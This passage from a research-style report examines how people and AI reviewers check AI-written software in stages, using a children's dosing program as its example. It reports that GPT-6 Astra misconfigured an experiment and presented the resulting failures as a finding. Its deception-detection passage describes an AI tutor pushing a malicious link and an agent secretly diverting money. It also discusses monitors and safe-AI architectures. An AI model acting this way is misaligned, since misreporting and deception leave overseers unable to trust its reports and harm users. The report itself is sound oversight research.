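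Manji proposes that agents have separate accounts, that only approvals from people count, and that agents have no permission to change that rule. For the hospital, this means the chief pharmacist approves the specification from an account that no agent can use.

The pharmacist should also avoid conditional approvals. One of Manji's engineers approved two changes "with one precondition", but GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged with the condition unmet. Similarly, a pharmacist who writes "approved, once the kidney table is updated" allows the work to proceed whether or not anyone updates the table. The pharmacist should instead reject the document until somebody has updated it.

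Accounts can show who gave an approval, but not how carefully that person read. Developers can miss defects in agents' code even when they review it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes the untested hypothesis that developers review requests less closely as the number in a session grows. It suggests letting low-risk actions proceed automatically and asking for approval of risky ones. Abdo and Brom's workflow needs only four approvals before execution, which seems few enough for a reviewer to take each one seriously, although some of the documents are long.

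### A different model or a fresh session

If an AI system checks the work first, the hospital has to decide which one. The easiest option is to have the agent that wrote a document review it in the same conversation. A new session with the same model would review it without the context of that conversation, and a different model would also not share the agent's training.

Abdo and Brom intended their reviewer to work without the conversation, but 39 of the 81 prompts they recovered included text from the orchestrator, such as claims that it had already fixed earlier findings. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether reviewing in a fresh session helps. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and scripts for talks), and Song had five errors planted in each. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) added models from other companies as reviewers. The scores below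 are F1 scores, which combine the share of planted errors a reviewer found with the share of its findings that were correct.

| Reviewer | F1 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, second review in the original session | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, new subagent that also saw the original request | 23.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, work only | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, first review in the original session | 27.1% |
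| Claude Opus 4.6, fresh session, work only | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, work only | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4, work only | 32.1% |

Only the lowest score, from a second review in the same conversation, differs significantly from the fresh session's score. Repeating a review in the same conversation is therefore a poor use of a review, but the results don't establish that a fresh session beats a single review in the original conversation, or that a different model beats a fresh session. The smallest outside model did no better than the author model reviewing its own work, so using a different model is not enough to improve a review.

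A different model may be more useful as an additional reviewer. One fresh-session review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, compared with 64 for two fresh-session reviews by Claude. The mixed pair would have found about 96 if the two models' misses had been independent, so the models tended to miss the same errors, as Kohli's nine judges did. The mixed pair was also not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so its advantage over two Claude reviews may come from GPT-5.4 being the stronger reviewer. All the work was in Korean, but many of Claude's reviews were in English, and the automatic scoring may have given those reviews too little credit.

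Which model scored higher seemed to depend on the kind of work. On code, Claude in a fresh session scored 40.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 29.8%. On tutorials, Claude scored 24.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 40.7%. Song did not test these differences for significance. If they are real, the hospital should give its specification to an outside model and could let the original model review the code in a fresh session.

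These reviewers were all looking for errors. Asking a model to judge which of two pieces of work is better raises another problem, because Panickssery and colleagues (2024), cited by Song, found that language models favour their own output. Starting a fresh session may not remove this bias, since the same model is likely to have the same preferences. A hospital comparing an AI-written specification with one by its own doctors should therefore not let the model that wrote the AI version choose between them.

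A model can also misjudge its own work when no comparison with others' work is involved. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's tasks and grades the results by the standard it sets for employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met that standard. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which covers an earlier round of these tests, describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A reviewer who saw only the final report might accept that finding, but one who checked the experiment's design could catch the faulty setting before any run started.

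### What review costs

Abdo and Brom's reviewer used at least 11.74 million tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word), or about 110,000 per review. This does not count the time people spent reading and approving. The workflow asks for one review per document, but the orchestrator kept ordering more. In the three projects whose transcripts survive at least in part, these extra reviews used 75.3% of the reviewer's tokens. Thirty of them followed a report of no blocking defects, and six of those thirty found a blocking defect in the revised document. Forbidding repeat reviews would have missed those six. Abdo and Brom suggest showing users the cost of each repeat and letting them decide whether to run it, but have not tried this.

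Review can account for a small share of the tokens used. In a run that Dhruv and colleagues describe, the reviewing agent processed about 106,000 tokens in the first cycle, compared with 2.4 million for the agent that did the translation. Dividing the work among many agents added more to the cost than review did. With the same model and the same 15 files, a team of parallel agents cost $43.68 at list prices, while one author and one reviewer cost $17.76, largely because every agent in the team had to read the same background material.

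The main drawback for people may be waiting. At Bashi AI, the median time from proposing a change to merging it rose from 1.0 to 21.7 hours once the approval rule applied to everyone, although the company also changed its testing and worked through a backlog in the same weeks. Both of its engineers said that review was worth the effort when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data. One of them ran a test that had passed the automatic check and saw it fail three times out of five. Reading the change on its own, or approving it again after an update that didn't alter it, added little. By that standard, the pharmacist would do better to work out a few doses by hand for children with kidney disease than to read the plan a second time.

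## Software and hardware with machine-checked proofs

Working out a few doses by hand tests the program only on those children, but a mathematical proof can cover every child. Machine-checked proof is the strictest form of staged checking. People approve a formal specification, which states in mathematical notation what the program must do. AI systems write the program and a proof that it meets the specification. A small program called a proof checker then accepts or rejects the proof, so nobody has to read it.

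For decades this cost too much for almost any software. The usual comparison is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to prove correct, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Language models write proofs much faster, and Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model makes up a nonsensical proof, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. AI has also increased the demand for proofs. Gavran (2026) observes in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* that people no longer fully understand the programs that agents write for them, so they need some other reason to trust the code.

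### One dosing rule as a formal statement

Suppose doctors give a drug at 10 milligrams per kilogram, up to 400 milligrams, in 50-milligram tablets. For a child who weighs *w* kilograms, the intended amount *x* is the smaller of 10*w* and 400. If dose(*w*) is the number of milligrams the program returns, the specification could require that for every weight from 5 to 150:

dose(*w*) ≤ *x* and *x* − dose(*w*) < 50

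The left half keeps the dose from being too high, and the right half keeps any shortfall below one tablet. Without the right half, a program that always returned zero would meet the specification.

The AI system writes a program that divides *x* by 50, drops any fraction and multiplies the result by 50. Dropping the fraction never raises a number and lowers it by less than one, so ⌊*x*/50⌋ ≤ *x*/50 < ⌊*x*/50⌋ + 1, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Multiplying by 50 gives dose(*w*) ≤ *x* < dose(*w*) + 50, which is what the specification requires. This proof holds for every weight, including weights nobody tested. A program that caps a dose at 400 milligrams and then rounds it up to 500 can't have such a proof, because it doesn't meet the specification.

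The pharmacist still has to judge whether 10 and 400 are the right numbers, and whether rounding down is acceptable. A child who weighs 9.9 kilograms gets 50 milligrams instead of 99, about half the intended dose, even though the program meets the specification. A proof that covers only the dose calculator stays valid even if the entry form sends the weight in pounds, and it can't reveal the missing kidney-function limit.

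### From application code to a chip design

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) gives the most detailed account of this way of working. In five weeks, Hickey, a specialist in formal methods, directed five long-running AI agents that produced a small computer system and a large body of mathematical proofs, none of which Hickey read. The system includes a program that runs several tasks at once, a compiler, and a processor design, which Hickey submitted for manufacture.

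Work on a component starts with a plain-English description of its purpose. Agents check the description for inconsistencies and gaps, and check which cases it covers and which it deliberately leaves out. They then interview Hickey, whose answers become the requirements.

Six rules are required in Hickey's method:

- Each piece of work comes with an implementation, a specification, a proof that the implementation meets the specification, tests, and a simpler restatement of the specification.
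- No claim counts without a suitable check. The proof checker handles mathematics, a named measuring tool handles numbers, and agents who argue against a design handle designs.
- A permanent log records every design decision, including errors and retractions.
- Nobody may weaken a statement to make it easier to prove.
- A person takes every irreversible step outside the project, such as submitting the chip or buying something.
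- A theorem may rest on an unproved assumption only if it names the assumption and says whether someone will prove it later or whether it belongs to another field, such as semiconductor physics.

The simpler restatement is for people to read. The proof checker confirms that it follows from the full specification, so it may guarantee less than the specification but never more. For example, a pharmacist could read "no child gets more than 400 milligrams" and rely on it without understanding the rest of the specification.

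The six advisory rules describe how Hickey ran this project. An agent on the strongest model coordinated the others and did the hardest design work, while executor agents did the building, proving and refuting. Each attempt had a small budget, and an agent that used it up had to stop and report failure. Major designs went through rounds of exploration and attack until further attacks revealed nothing new. Hickey met with the agents about once a day to settle open decisions, and a second agent confirmed each finished piece of work.

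Two of these advisory practices should probably be required: confirmation by a second agent, and the part of the coordination rule that bars any agent from controlling the tools used to audit it. A proof needs neither, because the proof checker is independent of whoever wrote the proof. Designs and measurements have no such checker, and Abdo and Brom's orchestrator erred when it judged its own file comparisons.

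### What the chip project measured

The agents wrote over 320,000 lines of mathematics in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, in 37 days. The proof checker guarantees that no incorrect proof entered the record, but it doesn't check whether the statements were the right ones. The error log is more informative, and records about 255 design errors that the checks caught in two weeks, including outdated citations, measurements quoted beyond their scope, and faulty statements.

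The proofs cover less of the chip than the paper's title may suggest. In the version first submitted, 288 of the 902 flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit) came from designs checked in Lean, and agents wrote the rest in an ordinary hardware language. Lean checks only the first step, from the specification to the generated parts of the design. For later steps, other programs search for any input on which two descriptions of the circuit would behave differently. The three checkers gave conflicting results twice, which the agents had to reconcile. There is no physical chip yet, and the manufacturer expects to deliver it in May 2027.

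Hickey's main claim is that proofs now speed up development instead of slowing it down, but the project has no reliable measurement of this. The project calculated the verification overhead once but withdrew the figure the same day, because another run changed it by a factor of 52. One of the three runs showed an overhead in the 10- to 100-fold range that Hickey had denied.

The project also needed a lot of human time. According to the logs, Hickey was engaged for 37 hours and 21 minutes over roughly the last five days, or nearly eight hours a day. The first count, 44 hours and 25 minutes, was too high because agents had been typing messages into one another's terminals and the logs had recorded their keystrokes as human. Manji's company had the same problem with approvals. Hickey vetoed only one design in 20 recorded meetings, which could mean that the designs were already good when they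 arrived or that a tired reviewer approved too much.

### Proofs for 123 existing libraries

Hickey's agents built new software around the proofs, whereas Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs about existing programs. Anthropic and Theorem, a verification start-up, began with fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any crash it. They turned each test into a statement that no input crashes the library. Claude wrote proofs of these statements, and the proof checker Rocq checked them.

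EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs built from 123 libraries, with inputs of less than 64 megabytes. Each program runs as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Within those limits, it finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude repaired some of the libraries before it could prove anything about them. The Russian news site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), reports that the work uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and that a program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof.

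The project took a few weeks, compared with seL4's 20 person-years, but the proofs establish different things. The seL4 proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification says for every input, whereas most of the library proofs show only that the test programs don't fail in certain ways. A dosing program that returns 440 milligrams instead of 200 doesn't crash, so it would pass. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) makes the broader point that logic errors rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. OpenNET also reports a result closer to seL4's, a proof that the Linux version of the compression library zlib follows its published standard.

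*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's proofs of more demanding properties of the code behind Signal, a widely used messaging app. A person guides an AI agent in writing the specification, and other agents then search for proofs on their own. They proved forward secrecy, for example, which means that someone who steals today's keys still can't read yesterday's messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. These depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a description of how the processor behaves.

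### World models and guaranteed safe AI

All these specifications describe what a program or a chip does. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), by David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, proposes specifications that describe what happens in the world as a result. The architecture borrows Drexler's separation of roles and adds proofs. AI services build a world model, a mathematical description of how the relevant part of the world works, and people review it. Other services help people state what they want in the language of that model. A planning system then looks for a policy, and a verifier checks that the policy meets the stated requirements in the model before anyone uses it.

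For a children's drug, the world model would include how the body absorbs and removes it. In a simple model, the average concentration in the blood during regular treatment is *D* / (*CL* × *τ*), where *D* is the dose, *τ* is the time between doses and *CL* is the clearance, or how fast the body removes the drug. If a drug leaves only through the kidneys and a child's kidneys work at half the normal rate, the concentration doubles. If the specification sets a safe maximum concentration for every child in the model, the verifier would reject a program that gives a child with impaired kidneys too much, even if nobody had written a rule about kidneys. Somebody would still have to include kidney disease in the model, but pharmacologists describing how drugs leave the body are more likely to think of it than a committee listing features for a program.

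Dalrymple also assigns AI services to look for gaps. Some search for events that the model allows but scientists would find very surprising. Others search for outcomes that meet the written requirements but people would strongly dislike, such as a full dose for a child with failing kidneys. To allow for uncertainty, the verifier uses a set of plausible models, and a policy has to do well enough even in the worst of them.

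Soares objects that one of the separate systems would end up dangerously intelligent. Dalrymple expects the planning system to be very capable, but answers that it can act only through policies that pass the verifier.

Dalrymple meant the architecture for much larger problems than drug doses, and hoped it could produce AI strong enough to end the period in which somebody might build a catastrophic system. This requires an accurate enough world model that people can understand, a short list of properties that would make disaster unlikely, and a way to check policies against both. Critics doubted all three, and one thought it implausible that anyone could prove even a robot factory safe. Dalrymple replied to a related worry, that people are bad at judging long formal specifications, by pointing to laws and to Google's several billion lines of code, every one of which at least three people have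 reviewed. He also expected people to notice a failed assumption before deployment. That seems right if the verifier can't find a proof, but less likely if the model leaves out something its reviewers don't know about either, because the proof would then succeed.

In 2024, Dalrymple and other researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, described a broader family of such methods, which they called "guaranteed safe AI". Its three parts are a world model, a safety specification that says which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a certificate others can check. Dalrymple now considers his 2022 draft largely outdated. He has developed the idea further as Safeguarded AI, a research programme of the British funding agency ARIA.

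By late 2026, AI systems can write proofs on the scale this plan needs, but world models remain harder. In the work on the 123 libraries and on Signal, the world model only has to cover a processor and its software, whose behaviour engineers have documented in detail. No comparable documentation exists for a sick child, let alone a society, so these results are good evidence for the verifier but very little evidence for the rest of the plan.

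### Statements that miss the point

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written for a company that sells verification, collects cases in which AI systems wrote formal statements that didn't mean what people intended. In one, researchers gave a model the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 45.) The model's formal version covered only whole numbers. No whole number *x* satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic an if-then statement is true when its condition can never hold, so the false claim became provable. Similarly, if the dosing rule's condition were "for every weight above 150 and below 5", any program would satisfy the rule, because no weight meets that condition.

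Errors like this are common. In a study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an agent wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematics. Lean accepted 89.5% of them as well formed, but only 60.5% had the same meaning as the original. Asking another model to check helps only partly. In a different study, AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written program specifications.

The hospital can test a specification before anyone attempts a proof, for example by checking whether a program that always returns zero, or one that doubles every dose, would meet it. If either would, the specification is too weak. Hickey's method requires similar tests to make sure the proof rules something out, but such tests catch only the faults that somebody thinks to try.

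### Assumptions outside the proof

A proof also depends on a description of the software or hardware, and that description can be wrong. One shortcut is having an AI system translate a program into Lean and proving things about the translation. If the translation leaves out what happens when a doctor enters no weight, the proof will not reveal the omission. When researchers asked Claude to model how the program Etcd keeps several computers in agreement, it produced essentially the textbook version of the method. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for matching the real code. Tolmach and Klaus suggest running the program and its translation on the same generated inputs and comparing the results, which catches some of the differences with little effort.

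Proving properties of the finished machine code avoids the translation step and any errors the compiler introduces. The library and Signal proofs both do this. The library proofs used a model of a RISC-V processor, while most hospital computers use x86 chips, which are harder to describe. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof covering a complete x86 program running on Linux, so this limit may not last long.

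Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that working at this level solves only a small part of the problem, because people still have to trust the descriptions of the processor and the operating system. Google's 26,000 trusted lines outnumber the 20,000 lines of the whole dosing program. But many projects can share a description of a processor, and the more people use it, the more likely somebody is to find its mistakes. Keles recommends that people name the properties they have proved and the assumptions they made, instead of calling software "formally verified".

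Some requirements have no satisfactory formal statement. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to the car's seat, whose design follows guidelines and preferences rather than a formula. The hospital could prove that a warning appears whenever a doctor overrides the maximum dose, but it would have to watch doctors use the program to find out whether a tired doctor notices and understands the warning. Most written reports and much scientific work also have requirements that can't be satisfactorily formalized. Proofs can still cover the parts that can be stated exactly, which leaves people more time to check the rest.

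### Verifying decisions instead of changes

Most software will not have a complete formal specification soon, but people can still shift their attention from the code to the statements it is based on. Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, argues that once agents work faster than anyone can review, people should verify decisions and contracts instead of each change. A decision records a choice, such as taking maximum doses from the pharmacy's database, and the reason for it. A contract states what two parts of a program must provide to each other. For example, the entry form must send weight in kilograms. Automatic checks then compare every change with these records.

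The argument rests on a simple model. Agents make *r* changes a day, and each relies on *k* pieces of written knowledge. Each piece has a probability *s* of being stale, meaning that its source has changed since someone last checked it. Reviewers read a share ρ of the changes and catch a fraction *d* of the stale-based ones they read. The number that escape each day is

*r* × [1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ] × (1 − ρ*d*)

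Suppose reviewers can read ten changes a day. With Gholinejad's illustrative values of *k* = 5, *s* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.8, the results are:

| Arrangement | Changes a day | Stale-based changes that escape |
|---|---|---|
| People read every change | 10 | 0.5 |
| Faster agents, same reviewers | 100 | 20.8 |
| The same, but only 1% of the knowledge is stale | 100 | 4.5 |
| Automatic checks on every change catch 90%; 5% is stale | 100 | 2.3 |

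Ten times as many changes lead to about 46 times as many escapes, because the reviewers read only a tenth of the work. A more capable agent doesn't fix this, since it can't tell from the code that the hospital has replaced its dosing handbook. The table also overstates how well automatic checks work. A check that compares a change with an outdated record will approve the change if the two agree, so someone has to keep the records current. But a stale record may still be correct, so not every escape is a mistake.

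Gholinejad argues that having AI systems review one another's changes would not replace recorded decisions. He reasons that a reviewer that only reads the code has the same outdated knowledge, however fast it reads, and that one that compares the code with those records is doing what he proposes. Tests can't replace the records either, because a test can show that the program returns 200 milligrams but not why the hospital chose that dose or whether the reason still holds.

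The evidence for the proposal is thin. Gholinejad examined 452 of the most popular projects on GitHub and found that nearly half had a file of instructions for coding agents. In the median file that named other files or folders, between 9.5% and 22% of those references were broken, depending on how he counted. That fits the idea that written knowledge goes out of date, but files that had missed more updates to their projects did not have more broken references. Gholinejad has also released a tool, OSTEON, and reports no measured effect from it. The agent carries out the tool's review step and can skip it, unlike a locked control. The tool's decision records were never used in its own development.

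It is also uncertain whether checking decisions takes less time than checking changes. Gholinejad expects it to, because decisions are fewer and change less often. In Hickey's project, which reserved human attention for statements, designs and rulings, the time Hickey spent grew over the five weeks. Some of that increase came from curiosity, and we can't infer much about a hospital from one expert who enjoys the work. Still, a chief pharmacist who agrees to approve only the decisions should not assume that this will take little time.

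## People checking parts of AI work: what experiments found

Approving decisions instead of code is another way to reduce how much a person has to judge at once. All such methods assume that people judge parts more reliably than wholes, and several experiments now provide evidence on this assumption. Most gave people smaller questions about a single answer. Only one had people check code that an agent had just written, which is similar to what they would do at the execution gate.

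### Sending the uncertain parts to people

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a method called subtask delegation on some of the 1,886 questions they had collected about facts, long texts, reasoning, expert knowledge and deception by AI systems. A small model, GPT-5-mini, splits a question into parts (about nine on average), answers each part and gives each answer a confidence score from 0 to 1. A person must answer every part that scored below 0.8 and may correct the others. GPT-5-mini then combines the answers into a final one.

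The researchers tried delegation with 59 people, only on the 191 questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. They used 69 of these for calibration and reported results on the other 122. The table gives the number of right answers by majority vote. Its last column covers a slightly larger set that includes pilot rounds.

| Type of question | Questions | People alone | Delegation | GPT-5-mini alone | Parts sent to people |
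|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact search | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 | 49% |
| Long reading | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 0.5% |
| Very hard exam questions | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 33% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 | 23% |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 21% |
| Deception (three datasets) | 17 | 9 | 0 | 14 | about 5% |
| All | 122 | 43 (35.2%) | 36 (29.5%) | 46 (37.7%) | 20% |

Delegation did worse overall than people working alone. Without the deception questions, it would have scored slightly higher, with 36 right out of 105 compared with 34 for people and 32 for GPT-5-mini, but differences that small could easily be due to chance.

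The fact-search results are the best evidence for the method. Each question chains together several facts that a person can look up separately, and people answered almost half of the parts. The two successes on the exam questions were similar. In one, about a particular note in a Scarlatti sonata, splitting the question gave people something definite to search for. People contributed almost nothing to the gain on long reading, where GPT-5-mini answered nearly all of the parts itself and scored the same as it did without delegation.

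The science questions went badly because their parts depend on one another. Identifying a molecule, for example, may require finding the one structure that fits several measurements at once. On some questions GPT-5-mini was at least 90% confident in every part, sent none to people, and was still wrong. The table may exaggerate the drop, though, because the correct option always came first in this dataset and people picked the first option unusually often.

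For the deception questions, people read a transcript and said whether the AI assistant in it was behaving suspiciously. With delegation, all 17 final answers were wrong. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a chat about gardening. GPT-5-mini split the task into ten questions about weeds, plants and keeping cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the 14 parts were about spreadsheet columns and payment checks. Xu and colleagues conclude that the model divided up the conversation's topic and left out the question of whether the AI was deceiving anyone.

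That explanation is convincing but may be incomplete. A system that missed the deception would answer "not suspicious", which is correct for about a third of the transcripts in the full datasets. The combined answers may therefore have stopped addressing the question, unless none of the 17 transcripts was honest.

The same thing could happen at the hospital. An AI system helping with the audit might split "Is this program safe for children?" into questions about the drug table, the entry form and the warning screen. People could answer all of these correctly without anyone asking whether a particular child gets a safe dose.

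Delegation also relies on the model's confidence to identify the parts it is likely to get wrong. On the deception datasets, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Xu and colleagues also tested sending whole questions to people when the model's confidence was low. Among 952 test questions, there were 85 that people got right and the model got wrong, and this rule sent only nine of those 85 to people.

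The participants in this study were not experts, and the researchers tried one small model and one way of splitting questions. The researchers scored the final answers, which doesn't show how well participants did on the parts. A hospital could do better with a pharmacist, a stronger model and a way of splitting questions that people have checked, but it shouldn't let the model alone decide which parts the pharmacist sees.

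### Keeping the original question in view

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, tested a version of the method revised to keep the overall question from getting lost. The model first states the overall objective and explains how each part relates to it. It can split unresolved parts further, and the person reviews the final answer. The study used 3,957 questions relevant to AI safety and 416 human raters, and took the most common answer among three raters.

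People's accuracy rose from 62.5% without help to 64.5% with the revised delegation. On questions that Gemini, the model doing the splitting, got right on its own, their accuracy rose by 11.5 points, but on questions it got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. That makes the help unsuitable for a gate, where the checker is there to catch the model's mistakes. When people judged detailed plans for unsafe actions by an AI agent, the share they correctly identified as unsafe fell from 89.7% to 84.9%.

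One likely reason is that people had little left to do. On questions about different cultures, the model filled in 96% of the parts, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none for the person to answer, so most people were reviewing the model's answers rather than adding their own. Shi and colleagues caution that the design of their comparison cannot prove that the help caused the change.

Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to a whole question. People adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% when it was wrong. Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them the model's, but have not tested this. Under this approach, the hospital pharmacist would work out a few doses by hand and write them down before seeing the program's results.

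### Confirmation bias

People who have already seen an answer tend to favour evidence that supports it, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Recchia and colleagues tested whether researching smaller questions could counteract this. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on law, surgery and Lojban, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw an answer from GPT-4 and knew only that its answers were right most of the time (75% were). Half also got a list of smaller questions to research, written by GPT-4 and ranked by importance. For a Lojban translation, the list might start with the exact meaning of one word.

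The list didn't help: people who had it got 73% of the questions right, and people without it got 74%. But where GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts judged that at least one question on the list was likely to point a non-expert towards the right answer, though often fewer than half of the listed questions were. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing the research, even when those answers were wrong.

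Showing people arguments for both answers looks more promising. Recchia and colleagues had half of the 192 participants in their experiment read the model's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. This made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but these participants were right more often when the model was wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. Debate rests on the same idea, and the experiments with human judges also found a modest benefit.

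Like these freelancers, a person checking an AI system's specification, design or program already has the system's answer in front of them. It may help to have a second system write the strongest case against the document and to give the pharmacist both together.

### Checking one function at a time

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied people overseeing a coding agent, which is much closer to checking a stage of work. Each of 36 participants did six short tasks, and in each task the agent wrote one Python function from a written list of requirements. Two functions were correct, two visibly failed the automatic checks, and two passed the checks despite containing a defect. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent before handing the code over. They were warned in the instructions that the automatic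 checks covered only basic functionality.

The researchers planted six silent defects, in software for something like a gym:

| What the function does | Planted defect | People who fixed it |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up each member's charges | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 |
| Merges duplicate class tags | Separates "HIIT" and "hiit" again while sorting | 6 of 12 |
| Builds a waiting list | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 |
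| Reports each machine's status | Keeps the first listed reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 |
| Lists who attended each class | Drops members from their second and later classes | 3 of 12 |
| Merges overlapping time slots | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 |

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. They probably would have found fewer in a program of 20,000 lines, but the study did not test that. It showed that even short code can be hard to check when the requirements are provided with it.

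Carelessness doesn't explain most of the misses, because in 65 of the 71 cases people did more than run the required checks. The difficulty was mainly in deciding what to test. In 23 cases they only did something general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the defect. From there, most people succeeded. They recognised the defect in 30 of the 35 cases and fixed it in 26. (Two other defects were fixed without such a targeted check.)

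The refund defect shows how specific a test has to be. Adding a charge and an equal refund exposes the defect, because the total should be zero and isn't. A test that adds a cancelled charge would miss it, because the function handles cancellations correctly.

### Why confidence was a poor guide

In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a defect and rated their confidence, the rating was 4 or 5 out of 5. On average, they were almost as confident about the defects they missed as about the ones they fixed. General checks help explain this, because rerunning an example that the function already handles will succeed whether or not there is a defect elsewhere. It reassures people without giving them new information. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but the beginners were not correspondingly less confident.

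Time spent was a better sign of whether someone had caught the defect. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went into the fixing. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were also somewhat informative relative to each person's usual rating. A hospital would learn more by asking a checker which cases they tried and what the results were than by asking how sure they are.

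Participants improved from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier work had turned out. Visible failures also seemed to make them briefly more alert. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct function came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. If the effect is real, checkers are more likely to miss a defect after approving a run of good components.

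The invented example assumed that stage checks catch 80% of serious errors, which these results suggest is too optimistic. If they catch 39%, and the final audit independently catches half of what remains, the chance of at least one serious error in the finished work rises from 3.0% to 1 − (1 − 0.10 × 0.61 × 0.5)³, or 8.9%, which is still lower than the 14.3% for an audit alone. A real gate would probably catch more than 39%, because Dissanayake and colleagues chose defects that automatic checks had already missed.

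### Where developers do their checking

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, conducted in July and August 2025, that show how people spread oversight across a project when nobody requires checks at set stages. Developers set limits beforehand, including bans on certain actions, such as deleting particular files. When they plan with the agent, they split the job into pieces they can test separately. One developer's process is close to staged checking: he or she settles the product requirements, then the technical specification, and then the interface and a full implementation plan, all before the agent writes any code.

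Developers rarely watch the agent while it works, which the researchers suggest is because small tasks finish quickly. Most of the checking described in the study happens afterwards, when it is harder. Developers find code they didn't write slow to understand, and after each correction they feel they have to reread everything because the agent may have changed other parts.

To save time, many of them treat the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it did, and passing tests as proof that the code is correct. The first habit can undermine checking in stages, because approving the design replaces checking the code. Suppose an engineer at the hospital approves a design in which the entry form sends weight in kilograms, and then assumes that the code does so too. If the agent writes a form that sends pounds, nobody notices. The second habit lets silent defects through, because the tests don't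 catch them.

Not everyone worked this way. One developer reads and approves every line of code that will become part of a larger system, while others let agents work freely on prototypes. Twelve of the 17 interviewees work at the same company as the researchers, and agents now take on longer tasks than they did in 2025. The interviews help identify shortcuts, but they can't show how common each one is or how many errors it lets through.

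### Pointing people to the decisions that matter

If people mostly fail because they don't know what to test, a monitor could show them where to look. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a system that lists the decisions a person should verify, with the evidence for each. An ordinary program splits the agent's code or activity log into small pieces of evidence and records where each came from. It then groups pieces that belong to the same behaviour, such as a condition, the operation it triggers and the result, and links related groups. An AI model reads the relevant groups and reports the decisions that seem important.

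The researchers tested eight models on three sets of 100 software cases. In the first set, they deleted requirements from the documentation, so that the code contained choices nobody had specified. In the second, they changed documented behaviour in ways that the existing tests didn't detect. The third came from real coding sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done.

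Organising the evidence improved most scores. GLM-5.3's score for finding the code responsible for a changed behaviour rose from 0.51 to 0.61, where 1 is perfect. But the best score for identifying the deleted requirements was 0.56, and in the real sessions the best models cited a correct piece of evidence in only 61% of cases. A list from such a monitor would leave out many decisions, and a checker who relied on it might not look for the missing ones.

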